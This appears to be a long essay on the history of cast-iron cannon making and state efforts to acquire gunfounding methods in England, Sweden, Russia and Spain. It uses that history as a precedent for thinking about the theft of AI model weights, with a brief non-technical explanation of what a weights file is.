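# Industrial espionage in cannon and gun making as a precedent for the theft of AI model weights

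## How iron guns were made, and what a model weights file is

Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, several European states and, towards the end of the period, some Japanese domains tried to get hold of their rivals' methods of making cannon. They smuggled guns, sent spies, hired foreign founders (the craftsmen who melt and cast metal) and copied technical books. Today, foreign states may be just as eager to get the model weights held by the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, stored as a file. In both cases, the question is how much of the capability a rival gets by taking the design of a powerful technology.

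Here, a design is whatever someone can write or draw, such as dimensions, plans, patterns and recipes. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words or drawings. Complementary inputs are what a design needs to be useful, which for a gun meant ore, fuel, machines, money and labour. Making a cast-iron gun required all three, in a mix that changed from step to step.

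### Smelting and judging the iron

A blast furnace was a tall stack that workmen filled from the top with iron ore and charcoal, while bellows blew air in near the bottom. Liquid iron gathered in the hearth until the founder let it out. The British trade centred on the Weald, a wooded district of the south-east. *British Gunfounding after the Weald* credits the district with almost all the country's cannon until the 1750s. The Fuller family cast guns there at Heathfield, and Blackman's *Gun Founding at Heathfield in the XVIII. Century* prints long extracts from their accounts and letters.

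The Fullers recorded the quantities they used, which were easy to write down. A ton of iron took 50 hundredweight of roasted ore and rather more than three loads of charcoal. Ore and charcoal took £2,240 of the £3,174 they spent on the furnace in 1754. The furnace's behaviour was harder to write down. "A Furnace is a fickle mistress and must be humoured," John Fuller told the Neapolitan envoy that year, explaining that his own had produced anything from 8 to 12 tons a week. The family had rules of thumb, such as beginning each season on small guns and working up, because they could not make the biggest ones in a furnace that had only just started. There were also open disagreements, including over how to stop lumps of hard ore from occasionally dropping unmelted into the hearth and spoiling the metal. The workmen thought a different slope to the furnace wall would cure this, but one of the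 Fullers thought the remedy "very uncertain".

Founders next had to judge whether the iron was fit for guns at all. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Cannon*, in the 1842 edition, explained that grey iron is the toughest kind, while white iron is brittle and too hard to bore. Telling good grey iron from middling grey iron was harder. In the 1860 edition, Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Cannon* repeated the signs of good iron that Moritz Meyer had listed: a fine grain, a greasy lustre, specks of graphite no bigger than pin heads, and a fresh break that "catches the fingers as if bristled with hooks". It also acknowledged that people doubted Meyer's rules and disagreed about whether a clear or a dull grey was better. Print probably can't convey much more of this kind of knowledge, because a reader can learn that the break should catch the fingers but has to handle a great many good and bad breaks to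 learn how much.

In the later eighteenth century, founders in several countries reduced the uncertainty by melting the iron twice. They remelted it in a reverberatory furnace, or air furnace, in which flame passes over the iron and the fuel is kept separate. The founder could pick iron he already trusted, add broken-up old guns, and mix several smeltings so that the faults of one offset those of another. Metal straight from the blast furnace varied for reasons "either unknown, or not under the control of the iron-master", in the words of the 1842 Encyclopaedia Britannica. Remelting still needed judgement, since iron that heats too slowly loses carbon and turns from grey to white. It also needed a furnace big enough to hold a whole gun. The Swedes mostly did not remelt their iron, because their ore was so good.

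In the same period, coke, which is coal baked to drive off impurities, replaced charcoal in British smelting and freed ironmasters from their dependence on woodland. Coke needed bigger furnaces and stronger blowing machines, and it produced a somewhat different metal. The chemist Gay-Lussac, whose analyses the 1860 Encyclopaedia Britannica reprinted, found about 1 per cent silicon in two charcoal irons and between 1.2 and 3.5 per cent in five coke irons. The encyclopaedia's writer thought silicon was one of the things that make iron brittle. During and after the Seven Years' War, when coke furnaces were first used to make British guns, the guns of the Carron Company in Scotland burst so often that the government withdrew them. Coke may not have been the only cause, since a poor mould can also make a gun burst.

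### Moulding and pouring

A drawing or a wooden pattern records the outside shape of a gun better than its other features, and for someone who already knew the trade that was often enough. When Naples wanted guns of French calibre in 1754, Fuller worked from a model he had received for the purpose and had twelve guns ready by 1 November, before anyone had signed the contract. But without the right measurements, good work was wasted. In 1732 the Board of Ordnance, the government office that bought guns for the army and navy, refused a batch of Fuller six-pounders (guns were named for the weight of their shot) because the borer had not compared the Board's new brass gauges with his old wooden ones.

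The mould was harder to describe. The older method used loam, a clayey earth that workmen sieved and beat together with horse dung, cow's hair or chopped straw so that it would dry without cracking. They wound straw rope round a tapering spindle, built a full-size loam copy of the gun on top, and painted the copy with wood ash so that nothing would stick to it. They then covered it with layers of fresh loam, drying each by fire. Finally they pulled out the spindle and removed the copy in pieces, leaving a hollow mould that could be used for only one gun.

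By 1842 British founders preferred sand, which they rammed round a reusable pattern inside an iron box and dried in a stove for about fifteen hours. To test the sand, a moulder squeezed a handful and checked whether it kept its form. The mould cracked in drying if the sand contained too much clay, and would not hold its shape if it contained too little. The 1842 Encyclopaedia Britannica gives no figure for the right amount of clay.

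Founders stood the finished mould upright in a pit. Wealden Iron Research Group's *WIRG Newsletter No. 82* (2025) describes one at Pippingford in Sussex, 4.5 metres deep, with an adjustable timber table at the bottom to suit guns of different lengths and a pipe for pumping out water. The newsletter also mentions David Carrick, whose will of 1680 gives his occupation as "gun noweller". It presumes that he assembled the core, the covered bar that kept the metal out of the bore, but his daily work was not recorded. Such men could bargain for higher wages. In 1741 the Fullers' moulder, John Hart, refused to work for less than ten shillings a week above his old rate, since other furnaces were paying that, and he got it.

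To pour a gun, a workman broke open the furnace's clay plug and the iron ran down a sand gutter into the mould, while others skimmed off the slag. If the sand was too dry, the metal carried some of it along. Every gun was cast with an extra length of metal at the muzzle end, called the head, which the founder later cut off. While liquid, the head pressed down on the metal below and made it denser. It also supplied more metal as the gun shrank, and caught dirt the skimmers had missed. The founder needed enough iron to fill the head as well as the gun. In *A Cast-Iron Cannon of the 1540s*, Awty (1987) discusses an early English gun that has lost its muzzle. He thinks the founder either allowed too short a head or ran short of metal, because the gun needed 1,400 or 1,500 pounds and the Wealden hearths of the day held somewhat less.

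After ten or twelve hours the gun was cool enough to move, but it might already have a hidden weakness. Research Press' *Big Guns* traces one such fault to the shape of the breech, the closed end that takes the force of the charge. A square breech had a zone of weak crystalline metal all round its back, and the powder could blow the whole end out in one piece. Gunmakers had mostly blamed such failures on the gases from the powder. Anyone who made an exact copy from a drawing of such a gun would have copied the weakness too.

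### Bronze, iron and the bored gun

Bronze, an alloy of copper and tin, was easier to cast than iron. It melts at a lower temperature, and the National Park Service notes that iron casting is much more sensitive to oxygen, impurities and the balance of ingredients. Bronze guns also fail less dangerously than iron ones, which fly to pieces rather than rupture, according to the Maryland Archaeological Conservation Laboratory's *Cannons, Cannons, and More Cannons*.

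States bought iron guns anyway because they were cheaper. In Henry VIII's England, the workmanship alone on a bronze gun cost ten shillings a hundredweight, and Awty points out that a finished iron gun sold for the same rate. Good iron guns also lasted. Bronze barrels drooped at the muzzle under rapid fire, whereas the iron 24-pounders at the siege of Badajoz in 1812 fired about 1,250 rounds each.

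An iron gun that burst usually had an internal fault: cavities (which founders called honeycombs), dirt, brittle metal, or a bore so far off centre that one wall was thin. Hollow casting, in which the founder cast the gun around a core, made several of these faults likely. The core could shift as the iron flowed in, and the boring tool then tended to follow the crooked hole. In solid casting, the founder cast the gun as a solid block and drilled out the bore. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Boring* describes how a powerful drive turned the gun on its axis while a steel cutter pressed into the metal. Founders found that solid-cast guns were stronger, with fewer honeycombs and a truer bore.

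A change in one step could cause problems in another. When the French foundry inspector Maritz switched to casting guns solid in the mid-eighteenth century, he looked for iron that was easy to bore, and many of the guns failed their tests. Some French foundries went back to casting around a core for a time.

Britain changed to solid casting after 1774, when Anthony Bacon proposed it to the Board on behalf of the ironmaster John Wilkinson. Tests favoured the method, and the Board ordered that all its guns be cast solid. The Wealden ironmasters, whose district had been making guns for more than two centuries, knew of the method and had enough skill and ore, but they lacked the boring mills it required and were apparently unwilling to pay for them. *British Gunfounding after the Weald* dates the end of most gun founding in the district to that refusal.

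### Proof

Before a gun was accepted, it had to pass proof, a test in which it was fired with a heavier charge than it would use in service. A gun that survived was said to have "stood proof". At Woolwich, near London, the proof charge for a 24-pounder was 18 pounds of powder, compared with 8 in service. *Concealed plugs and rotten trunnions* (Brown, 2001) describes how the Board's men tested guns in the 1780s. They fired each gun on two separate days, used an instrument to find flaws in the bore and check its straightness, and then forced water down the barrel to reveal cracks. If a gun failed, the founder bore the loss. John Fuller compared casting large guns to playing for high stakes at White's, a London gaming club.

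The Board's proof books for 1780 and 1781 allow a rough comparison of founders, since all of them were supplying the Board with iron guns under its new rule that guns be cast solid. The figures are Brown's.

| Founder | Guns offered | Guns rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Matthews | 1,623 | 77 | 4.7% |
| Walkers of Masborough | 1,417 | 70 | 4.9% |
| Anthony Bacon | 867 | 126 | 14.5% |
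| John Cookson | 553 | 85 | 15.4% |
| David Tanner | 112 | 95 | 84.8% |

Tanner knew what the Board wanted, but this plainly did not help him much. Some of the gap may come from his casting mostly large guns, and some from different ore and fuel. But when one of his guns burst in June 1781, the Dutch masters of the royal foundry examined the metal and found the broken part "full of dirt". Another burst at sea, in action against two privateers. In 1783 the Board's inspector had a Tanner gun cut open and found five iron screws hiding defects. Brown leaves open whether Tanner was incompetent, dishonest or both. She thinks the Board put up with him because good founders were scarce in wartime. His agent eventually shipped a load of the rejected guns to Istanbul and sold them there.

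Even an established foundry always had some guns rejected. Over ten years in the mid-nineteenth century, 64 guns in every thousand failed the Woolwich inspection and 44 failed the proof firing. Some that passed burst later under moderate charges, and the 1860 Encyclopaedia Britannica suggests that proof itself may have damaged them. Someone learning the trade from a book could tell from proof that a gun was bad, but seldom which step had spoiled it.

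### What a weights file is

A large AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long calculation that uses billions, or sometimes trillions, of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are random at the start of training, and so is the output. Training software feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of the next word or piece of a word with the actual one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually add further rounds that reward good answers or successfully completed tasks. When training ends, they save the weights.

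Running the model means doing the calculation with the weights fixed. Software converts a request into numbers, combines them with the weights through successive layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. It then picks one piece and repeats the process. Running the model requires the weights file, a program that performs the operations in the right order, and suitable computers, many of them for the largest models. Nobody who trained the model has to be present.

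The weights file does not contain the developer's training data, training code or method. The training data is a separate and far larger collection, and although a model can reproduce scraps of it, nobody can recover the whole from the weights. The method includes which data to use and in what order, which settings to use, how to notice early that a run is going wrong, and what the team tried last year that failed. Some of this is in documents, and some is tacit knowledge in much the same sense as John Hart's.

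Weights are therefore somewhat hard to describe in foundry terms. Like a gun design, they are information that a thief can copy perfectly, but they are not instructions for making a model. They are closer to a finished gun that has passed its proof firing, if its owner could duplicate that gun for the price of some storage.

The value of a theft depends on whether the thief wants to use the technology, make more of it, or make the next improvement. Using a captured gun takes powder, shot and a crew, while using a stolen model takes computers, power, software and some competent staff. Making guns took a foundry and everything else described above. Copying a model file costs almost nothing, but training a comparable model from scratch takes the data, the code, the method and far more computing. A thief who cannot do that still depends on further thefts to get the next improvement.

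Improving a gun or a model takes yet another ability. The Wealden founders made good guns for generations but still lost the trade to a better method that someone else had proposed. A thief who wants to build a stronger model than the one he stole has a few advantages that the captor of a gun never had. He can train the stolen model further, use its answers to train another, and, if it is capable enough, have it help with the research.

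## English cast-iron guns and the foreign states that wanted them, 1543 to 1650

England got its iron-gun industry partly by hiring foreigners. Early in his reign Henry VIII bought most of his bronze guns from Flanders, which was expensive and made him depend on the goodwill of its Habsburg rulers. So he set up gun foundries in London and recruited abroad for them. In 1523 a royal agent hired several Italian gunners and founders, including the Arcana family of Cesena. By 1529 Peter Baude, a French bell and gun founder, was working at Houndsditch, as were the English founders John and Robert Owen.

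### Who cast the first guns at Buxted

The furnaces were in the Weald, and many of their workers had come from northern France or were the sons of men who had. *The Queenstock furnace at Buxted, Sussex* (Awty 2003) dates the blast furnace at Buxted to about 1490, which would make it the earliest known in England. In the next decade or two, founders at nearby Newbridge made cast-iron guns in two parts, a barrel and a chamber for the powder. If the gunners screwed the chamber in, the heat of firing made it swell, and it had to cool before they could reload. If they wedged it in, a loose wedge could weaken the shot or injure the crew. A muzzle-loading gun cast in one piece had neither problem, but in England only the bronze founders could make one.

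By tradition, Ralf Hogge cast the first English iron cannon at Buxted in 1543 with Baude's help. Local histories still repeat this, including The Weald of Kent, Surrey and Sussex's *Ralph Hogge*, which puts his birth at about 1525, so he would have been about eighteen. But the Crown paid William Levett, the parson of Buxted, and Hogge was Levett's servant. According to *William Levett (rector of Buxted)*, Levett left Hogge four pounds and six tons of cast iron, and Hogge carried on the business until he died in 1585.

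The date is also less certain because it comes from the chronicler Holinshed, who wrote a generation later. The first archival proof Awty could find is from July 1545, when the Privy Council told Levett to send the guns he had ready to Portsmouth. Awty thinks Buxted was producing only a few guns in the autumn of 1544 and was in full production by the following July. In December 1546 the Crown paid Levett £200 towards "120 iron pieces".

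Baude may be the reason for the change. Another chronicler, John Stow, says that he cast iron guns after the king returned from Boulogne at the end of September 1544, and Awty suggests that he went to Buxted that November. He presumably showed the ironfounders how to adapt the patterns for bronze guns to make moulds for iron ones. If so, the method combined Baude's knowledge of how to mould a gun in one piece with the Wealden men's knowledge of how to get good iron out of a blast furnace, and neither side had all of it beforehand.

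England probably wasn't first, either. Founders in the duchy of Jülich, on the lower Rhine, were casting iron guns upright in pits in 1539 and 1540, and the technique may have reached Sussex through Henry's alliance with the Duke of Cleves, who also ruled Jülich. A list of the guns at Portsmouth in February 1547 includes eleven cast-iron sakers, guns that fired a ball of five or six pounds. Nine were Levett's and two were "of Flanders making". Over the next eighty years, the Weald stood out for making a great many iron guns that were both cheap and good.

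Historians disagree about why English cast-iron guns were good. *Guns, Sails and Empires* (1965), Carlo Cipolla's book and the best known on the subject, credits the Wealden ore, which contained phosphorus and in Cipolla's view made tough iron. Rhys Jenkins, writing in the 1930s, gave more weight to new moulding techniques and to the long, narrow shape that the founders had copied from bronze guns. If Cipolla was right, a foreign king who hired Sussex founders could still have made worse guns at home without similar ore. Swedish founders later succeeded with their own ore, which suggests that Wealden ore was at least not essential.

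### Prices, output and customers

Iron guns cost £10 a ton in 1549, 1577 and 1598, and £13 6s 8d a ton by 1611. In 1637 John Browne, the king's gunfounder, was still charging the 1611 price for ordinary iron guns, and he offered the Admiralty 30 tons of bronze guns for £4,178. That was about £139 a ton, ten times his price for iron, and Browne claimed the total was £600 below the market rate.

The best snapshot of output comes from November 1588, a few months after the Spanish Armada, when two officials toured the furnaces of Kent and counted the guns. The Wealden Iron Research Group (2004) printed the officials' lists in full. The totals below include guns already on their way to London.

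| Furnace | Sakers | Minions | Falcons | All guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsmonden | 0 | 68 | 46 | 114 |
| Ashurst | 9 | 40 | 30 | 79 |
| Barden | 6 | 35 | 18 | 59 |
| Cowden | 14 | 24 | 20 | 58 |
| Chiddingstone | 16 | 18 | 24 | 58 |
| Total | 45 | 185 | 138 | 368 |

Minions and falcons were smaller than sakers, so these were mostly light guns of the kind merchant ships carried. The equivalent lists for Sussex, which also had furnaces, seem not to have survived. For a very rough comparison, the military-history site Weapons and Warfare puts the output of Spain's foundry at Seville at barely three dozen guns a year in the first half of the seventeenth century. Those guns were of average calibre, so the gap in firepower was narrower than the gap in numbers.

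The English government bought few iron guns. Thomas Browne, the royal founder before his son John, supplied it with 181 between 1598 and 1617, and with none in several of those years. Shipowners and foreigners bought far more. In 1619 John told officials that he had 200 men at work and that the Dutch had bought and exported more than half of his guns under licence (Brown 2005, *John Browne, Gunfounder to the Stuarts*). The industry that the Crown wanted ready for wartime therefore depended on sales to other countries.

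### Bonds, licences and smuggling

Hogge complained in 1574 about guns sold abroad. That March the Crown began to take signed bonds from men in the trade, each promising to pay a fixed sum if he cast or sold iron guns without a licence from the Queen. Waalt's *SP 1573/4 March*, a calendar of the state papers, lists five of these bonds from the first four days of the month.

*That no Ordnance should be Exported except through certain Named Ports, c.1587* (University of Bristol, 2005) records stricter rules from about 1587. Guns could leave only from Rochester, Meeching in Sussex, the Tower wharf in London, Hull and Bristol. A merchant who wanted to send guns to another English port had to give a bond for twice their value, then bring back a certificate of delivery signed by the mayor and customs officers there and bearing the town's seal. The ship's master also had to give a bond. The buyer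 had to promise that the guns were for his own use and that he would produce them whenever an official asked.

This suggests that smugglers declared the guns for an English port and sailed abroad, or landed them as promised and shipped them out later. Some presumably also had help from officials, because the rules threatened mayors and customs officers with prison or loss of office if they certified a delivery without knowing that it had taken place.

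When the two officials toured Kent in 1588, they took bonds from the founders they met. At Cowden, the furnace owner had contracted to deliver 55 tons of metal a year to two London merchants, Luckantius Roper and Giles Fleming, who had separately bound his gunfounder to cast it into guns. The officials had bonds from the owner and the gunfounder, but pointed out that they also needed one from the merchants, who would own the guns.

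In 1590 ten Kent ironmasters gave bonds of £2,000 each, enough to buy 200 tons of guns at the time. Each also found two sureties, who would lose £200 apiece if he broke the terms of his bond. The trade was small, and the ironmasters largely stood surety for one another. John Phillips, Thomas Johnson and Francis Johnson, for example, each had the other two as sureties. A founder in that position had good reason to stop his neighbour from selling abroad, but just as good a reason to keep quiet once the guns had gone.

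James I tightened the controls. In 1617 he licensed Sir Noel Caron to export 200 iron guns for the forts of the Netherlands, and declared that he would grant no more licences for some time. The next year the government turned down requests from Venice and from the Dutch navies. In January 1619 the Privy Council learned of 130 guns at Brenchley, in Kent, awaiting shipment to the Netherlands.

John Browne's explanation shows how a lawful licence could lead to an unlawful export. A few years earlier, he and his father had held special warrants to make 200 large guns, and smaller ones in proportion, for Elias Trip, the leading Dutch arms dealer. They cast more than Trip needed, and the surplus stayed at Millhall wharf. Caron's merchant then bought more guns from Browne, hoping for another licence. Browne said he had no orders at the time from the king or the East India Company, and could not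 have kept his men at work without the sale. That December the Council ordered officials to seize guns at Millhall that were about to go "by stealth beyond the seas".

The best-documented Spanish attempt came in 1620. The Earl of Gondomar, Spain's ambassador, had a licence for 100 guns. Stephen Aynscombe, who ran Pounsley furnace in Sussex, was to supply them, and a ship called the *Pearl* was to carry them to Portugal, then under the Spanish crown. The government decided that the paperwork was false. It seized 79 guns at Pounsley and Lewes and had the furnace fire put out, and Aynscombe fled abroad. Brown calls the licence forged, but Tim Cornish argues in a bulletin of the Wealden Iron Research Group (2006) that it was probably genuine. Gondomar was one of the king's closest companions and hardly needed to smuggle, and Londoners hated him. The Council also had to suppose that someone had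 taken the privy seal to Lewes to explain the seal on the licence. James pardoned Aynscombe in July 1621, and he went back into business. The pardon doesn't settle the matter, since James had diplomatic reasons to let it drop, but the Council's explanation of the seal is hard to believe.

After this affair the government set up a commission, which decided to allow only two furnaces to cast guns. A royal patent gave the merchant trade to Sackville Crowe, a minor official with a friend at court, and left the Brownes with the king's orders. They protested that these gave them less than a month's work a year, and that nobody could cast large guns without first casting many smaller ones, which only merchants bought. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Fullers later worked by much the same rule. If they were right, the government also risked losing its own supply of large guns by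 keeping guns from foreigners.

### What the buyers could learn from a gun

The Dutch, Venetian and Spanish efforts described so far all aimed to get finished guns, which was sensible for most of these buyers. Cossart (2024) argues in *Contractor states and globalization of the market for naval artillery technology (1500–1750)* that historians have put too much value on states making their own weapons. He points out that European states seldom made what they fought with and could usually buy good guns from whichever region specialised in them.

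A buyer could also learn a gun's design by measuring it. The drake, a light gun with a tapered chamber for a smaller charge, spread in this way. Someone in Spain invented it in the sixteenth century, the Dutch copied it in the 1610s, and Maurice of Orange gave some to the future Charles I, who had one cast. John Browne then spent several years working out how to make drakes in iron. In 1626 he cast six light guns that survived a double proof and weighed less than bronze ones, although the master gunner of England reported that they shot "uncertainly".

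Browne's innovation was partly that he refined the metal. The government liked the result enough to forbid its general sale or export. In 1629 the Venetian ambassador reported that the English had a newly invented gun weighing less than half as much as the usual kind, and that anyone taking one abroad needed a royal licence or had to leave heavy security. Knowing the weight and the rules would have been little help to a founder in Venice. Nobody today knows how Browne refined his iron, even though many of his bills and letters survive.

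Some gunmakers learned from a captured or purchased specimen, which suggests that the method did not always travel with people. Chinese forces first fought the Portuguese in 1521, and by 1523 workshops in Beijing were making copies of Portuguese swivel guns. Japanese smiths copied the first Portuguese muskets to reach them and soon became renowned makers. But China had invented gunpowder weapons and had a large arms industry, and the swivel guns fired balls of under a pound. For heavier artillery, the Ming government got cannon and artillerymen from Macao in the 1620s, and in the 1640s it hired a Jesuit, Adam Schall, to make guns in Beijing. The Portuguese at Macao in turn hired two Chinese masters in 1623 to cast iron guns for them. A specimen seems to have been enough for craftsmen who could already make something similar, but rulers who wanted a kind of gun that their own founders had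 never made usually looked for people who knew how to make it.

The English rules described above covered guns, ports and merchants, but none tried to keep the founders at home. Parliament passed laws against luring craftsmen abroad only in the eighteenth century. Spain still had trouble recruiting for its foundries, which were short of skilled labour. According to Weapons and Warfare, Protestant gunsmiths eventually refused to work there because Spain would not exempt them from the Inquisition. Spain later established an iron-gun foundry at Liérganes.

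### Sweden

The Dutch had more success moving the industry itself. Brown argues that their merchants began to build up gunfounding in Sweden once they could no longer rely on English suppliers. The timing fits, since England imposed its restrictions between 1617 and the early 1620s and the great Swedish expansion followed soon after. But the restrictions probably only hastened the change, because the Swedes had been casting iron guns since the 1580s and had advantages that no English policy could have removed. The Trip family, who had been good customers of the Brownes, came to own a cannon foundry at Julitabruk. The Rijksmuseum's *Hendrik Trip’s Cannon Foundry in Julitabruk, Sweden*, a note on a painting of the foundry, attributes the choice of site to its iron ore, water power, cheap labour and wood.

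The central figure was Louis de Geer, a financier from Liège who settled in Sweden in 1627. According to the Dutch documents in *Bijdragen en Mededeelingen van het Historisch Genootschap. Deel 29*, Willem de Besche, an immigrant already well known in Sweden for his skill with metals, had drawn de Geer's attention to the ironworks at Finspång. De Besche thought the works could grow a great deal. De Geer had capital and connections, but he still lacked skilled workers.

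De Geer brought over Walloons, people from the French-speaking southern Low Countries. *Iron and Steel in Sweden* attributes this to his need for skilful workmen and describes the Walloons as a race of smiths from the valleys of the Ardennes. They came as a group of charcoal burners, blast-furnace men, refiners, hammersmiths and founders. Wallonia.be, the region's promotional site, adds that they knew how to build very large furnaces and how to stack logs so that the charcoal gave better iron. The detail about the logs is more believable than the site's claim that only Walloons could build such furnaces, which may be promotional exaggeration. It is also a good example of tacit knowledge, because a spy could have sketched a charcoal stack in an afternoon but would still have had to learn how to burn one.

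De Geer built blast furnaces and gun foundries at Finspång and had the forges rebuilt on the Walloon pattern. The handbook *Sweden* credits his works with turning Norrköping, the port that shipped their products, from a minor place into one of the country's chief towns. *The History of the Swedes* records that founders at Finspång and Stockholm cast everything from one-pounders to forty-eight-pounders. Sweden was therefore making very heavy guns as well as light ones like those that had filled the Kent wharves in 1588.

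In 1635 John Browne told the Admiralty that Swedish guns had "so beaten down the market beyond seas" that he no longer made any for export. He was asking for a monopoly on iron pots and kettles at the time, so he had good reason to exaggerate, but he had made his living from exports and was unlikely to have given them up by choice. He also warned that without other work his men would have to look for jobs overseas, and that the trade of making iron guns would then "be lost". The Weald lost its foreign trade to Sweden but kept its home market for more than another century.

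### Tula

Russia tried the same approach with a less developed iron industry. Andries Winius, an Amsterdam-born merchant, had been trading in Russia since 1627. In 1632 the Russian government authorised him, his brother Abraham and a partner, Julius Willeken, to build the country's first industrial ironworks, a water-powered plant in the Tula district (Kotilaine, *Winius, Andries Dionyszoon*). They took in two more investors, Peter Marselis and Thomas de Swaen, and received a ten-year monopoly on making iron and weapons.

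Russia had no workers with the right skills, so the company brought gunsmiths to Tula from the Low Countries and Sweden. Sweden had imported its own experts only a few years earlier. Russian peasants did the work that needed the least teaching, felling timber and working the charcoal pits. The owners spent much of their time quarrelling. The first partnership had broken up by 1638. A new one, of Winius, Marselis and Thielman Akkema, fell into serious conflict in 1647, and Marselis and Akkema took over the works the next year. Winius left the iron business and received a monopoly on tar as compensation.

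The tsar had obtained an ironworks and foreign masters to run it by open agreement, but he still could not meet his army's needs from domestic production. In 1653, twenty-one years after the first concession, he sent Winius back to the Netherlands to buy weapons and munitions and to hire officers. By then, kings and merchants had brought the method to England, Sweden and Russia by moving the people who practised it, and there is no sign that they used stolen plans. Russia had the least local skill of the three for the newcomers to build on, and it remained a minor producer of guns until Peter the Great's reforms around 1700.

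## Spain's gun foundry at Liérganes and La Cavada

Spain also got its iron-gun industry from the Walloons, at about the same time as Sweden. It already had a good bronze foundry at Seville. But the crown's attempts to cast iron guns at home, which began in 1574, had all failed, according to *Chicas de hierro* (Bartolomé Marcos and Díaz García, 2017), a study of the workers at the foundry that finally succeeded.

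### Curtius and the first furnaces

Northern Spain had plenty of ironworkers, especially in the Basque Country, but they never melted iron. They used small hearths called bloomeries, which turned the ore into a soft lump for smiths to hammer into bars. *Aproximación histórica y metalúrgica a los primeros hornos altos españoles* (Setién and Díez-Aja, 2008) points out that this left about half the metal in the slag, and that smiths could build only small, crude guns from the rest. To cast a gun, a founder needed half a ton or more of liquid iron. That took a taller furnace, stronger bellows, and men who could choose the ore and run the furnace. Beginners could fail even at much smaller castings. In the mid-eighteenth century, founders in Lima tried to cast iron cannonballs, failed, and had to make them out of bronze. *Historia de una empresa siderúrgica española* (Alcalá-Zamora y Queipo de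 Llano, 1974) takes this story from Jorge Juan and Antonio de Ulloa, two naval officers who later spied for Spain in Europe.

In 1602 Philip III's government sent an ambassador to look for founders in Liège, then one of the best places in Europe for casting iron. Jean Curtius, who supplied munitions to Spain's army in Flanders, eventually came. War, religious persecution and overproduction had depressed the Liège iron trade, and a truce with the Dutch had cut the demand for guns, so investors and craftsmen were willing to leave. In 1613 Curtius offered to build a foundry in Spain, and the crown gave his company a fifteen-year monopoly.

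He tried the Basque Country first, but the forge owners there did not want a blast furnace competing with them for charcoal. In 1617 he settled on Liérganes, near Santander. It had ore, woods and a river, but no blast furnaces, so no local men knew how to run one. He bought an old forge, mainly for its rights to the river water, and hired local masons to build two furnaces.

Sources disagree about when the works began. Hacienda Riquelme Blog's *Cartagena and the Royal Artillery Factory at La Cavada* (2015) dates the first furnaces to 1618, and Setién and Díez-Aja date them to 1623. Wikipedia's *Royal Artillery Factory of La Cavada* dates the foundry's establishment to 1622 and its full operation to fifteen years later. Bartolomé Marcos and Díaz García think the furnaces were ready by 1622, but the crown was still trying to bring founders and other workers from the Low Countries in 1624. When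 Curtius died in 1628, short of money and in poor health, the works had produced nothing of note.

Production took off only around 1635, under Jorge de Bande, a Luxembourger who had bought out his partners. Fifteen years is therefore about right if the count starts in 1622, but more than twenty years had passed since Curtius made his offer. Curtius had a monopoly, a site, royal support and a partner who knew the technical side, but for much of that time he seems to have lacked enough experienced founders. He also ran out of money, and it is hard to know which problem held him back more.

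By 1640 the works had cast 1,171 guns and more than 245,000 cannonballs. De Bande's founders had learned to make guns up to 30 per cent lighter without weakening them, and he had built a second pair of furnaces nearby at La Cavada. Liérganes closed in 1795, while La Cavada continued, with interruptions, until 1826. Setién and Díez-Aja put the two sites' combined output at 26,000 serviceable guns. *Estado y empresa en la provisión de armas de fuego* (González Enciso, 2019) gives their average output in the eighteenth century as about 210 guns a year.

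The local people called the newcomers Flemings, although nearly all of them were French-speaking Walloons, and treated them badly for almost two centuries. The crown gave their descendants full legal equality only in 1794. This isolation probably helped keep the furnace trades in the same few families.

### Spies and hired experts

In the 1750s the foundry was doing better than ever. It still belonged to the family of de Bande's widow, now headed by the Marquis of Villacastel, and it delivered about 5,500 good guns between 1740 and 1759. Its founders cast them hollow, in sand moulds, and did not turn the outside on a lathe. Alcalá-Zamora y Queipo de Llano calls them the ugliest and best guns in the world.

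Charles III, who became king of Spain in 1759, had been unhappy with some guns he ordered from La Cavada in 1756, when he was king of Naples. He had placed that order two years after his envoy went to the Fullers in Sussex. He also wanted the state to control industries that mattered in war. He ended the family's monopoly in 1760 and put the army in charge of the works in 1763, and the expropriation was complete by 1769. The army was also supposed to introduce solid casting, which Spain had been learning about through spies and hired foreigners.

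The spying had begun under the previous king, whose minister, the Marquis of Ensenada, paid young Spaniards to study abroad and collect any technical information that might improve Spanish industry. Juan and Ulloa made the best-known journeys. Lafuente and Peset (1981), in *Política científica y espionaje industrial en los viajes de Jorge Juan*, date these journeys to 1748–1751 and think the two men had a far-reaching influence on the Spanish Enlightenment. But Juan's work in London was mostly about ships, and he is remembered for luring English shipwrights to Spain.

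Three less famous missions mattered more for guns: those of Enrique Enriqui (1750–1751), Dámaso Latre and Agustín Hurtado (1751–1755), and José Manes and Francisco de Estachería (1751–1761). Helguera Quijada argues in *Las misiones de espionaje industrial en el extranjero* that the renewal of Spain's military metalworking began with their reports. The timing fits, because La Cavada was experimenting with solid-cast guns by 1761 or 1762, more than a decade before Britain's Board of Ordnance ordered all its iron guns cast that way.

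As well as using the reports, the crown recruited staff from abroad. In 1754 it had brought over Francisco Richters, a German who became the foundry's technical director, and it later recruited French founders at great expense. Richters tried to introduce the methods of the Maritz family. The elder Jean Maritz, a Swiss founder, had developed a machine for boring bronze guns that were cast solid, and his son, also named Jean, spread the method through the French royal foundries.

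The younger Maritz also came to Spain, to reorganise the bronze foundries. According to Gibraltar's Ministry for Heritage, the boring machines that Seville installed in 1768 stood three kilometres from the foundry because the River Guadaíra drove them. At first, workmen finished the outside of each gun by hand. In 1779 Seville got machines that bored and finished a gun at the same time, which probably halved the work. Maritz had returned to France ten years earlier, so the Spanish founders could evidently manage without him by then.

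Britain also hired experts from abroad. In about 1770 Jan Verbruggen and his son Pieter left the Dutch state foundry at The Hague for the royal foundry at Woolwich, where they set up horizontal boring machines. They were the Dutch masters who later found dirt in David Tanner's burst gun. The Maritzes and the Verbruggens were bronze founders, but Richters had to make the new method work with iron straight from a blast furnace.

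### Eighteen years under the army

The river ran too low in summer to drive the bellows, so the founders had only one campaign a year, from about November to May, and could not correct mistakes quickly. The first three or four campaigns under the army produced some guns perhaps as good as the old ones, but then the guns began to burst. In February 1768 Richters admitted that he did not know how to stop it and asked for a committee of experts. From 1768 to 1772, the number of guns that passed proof fell to about 30 per cent of its level in the previous three years.

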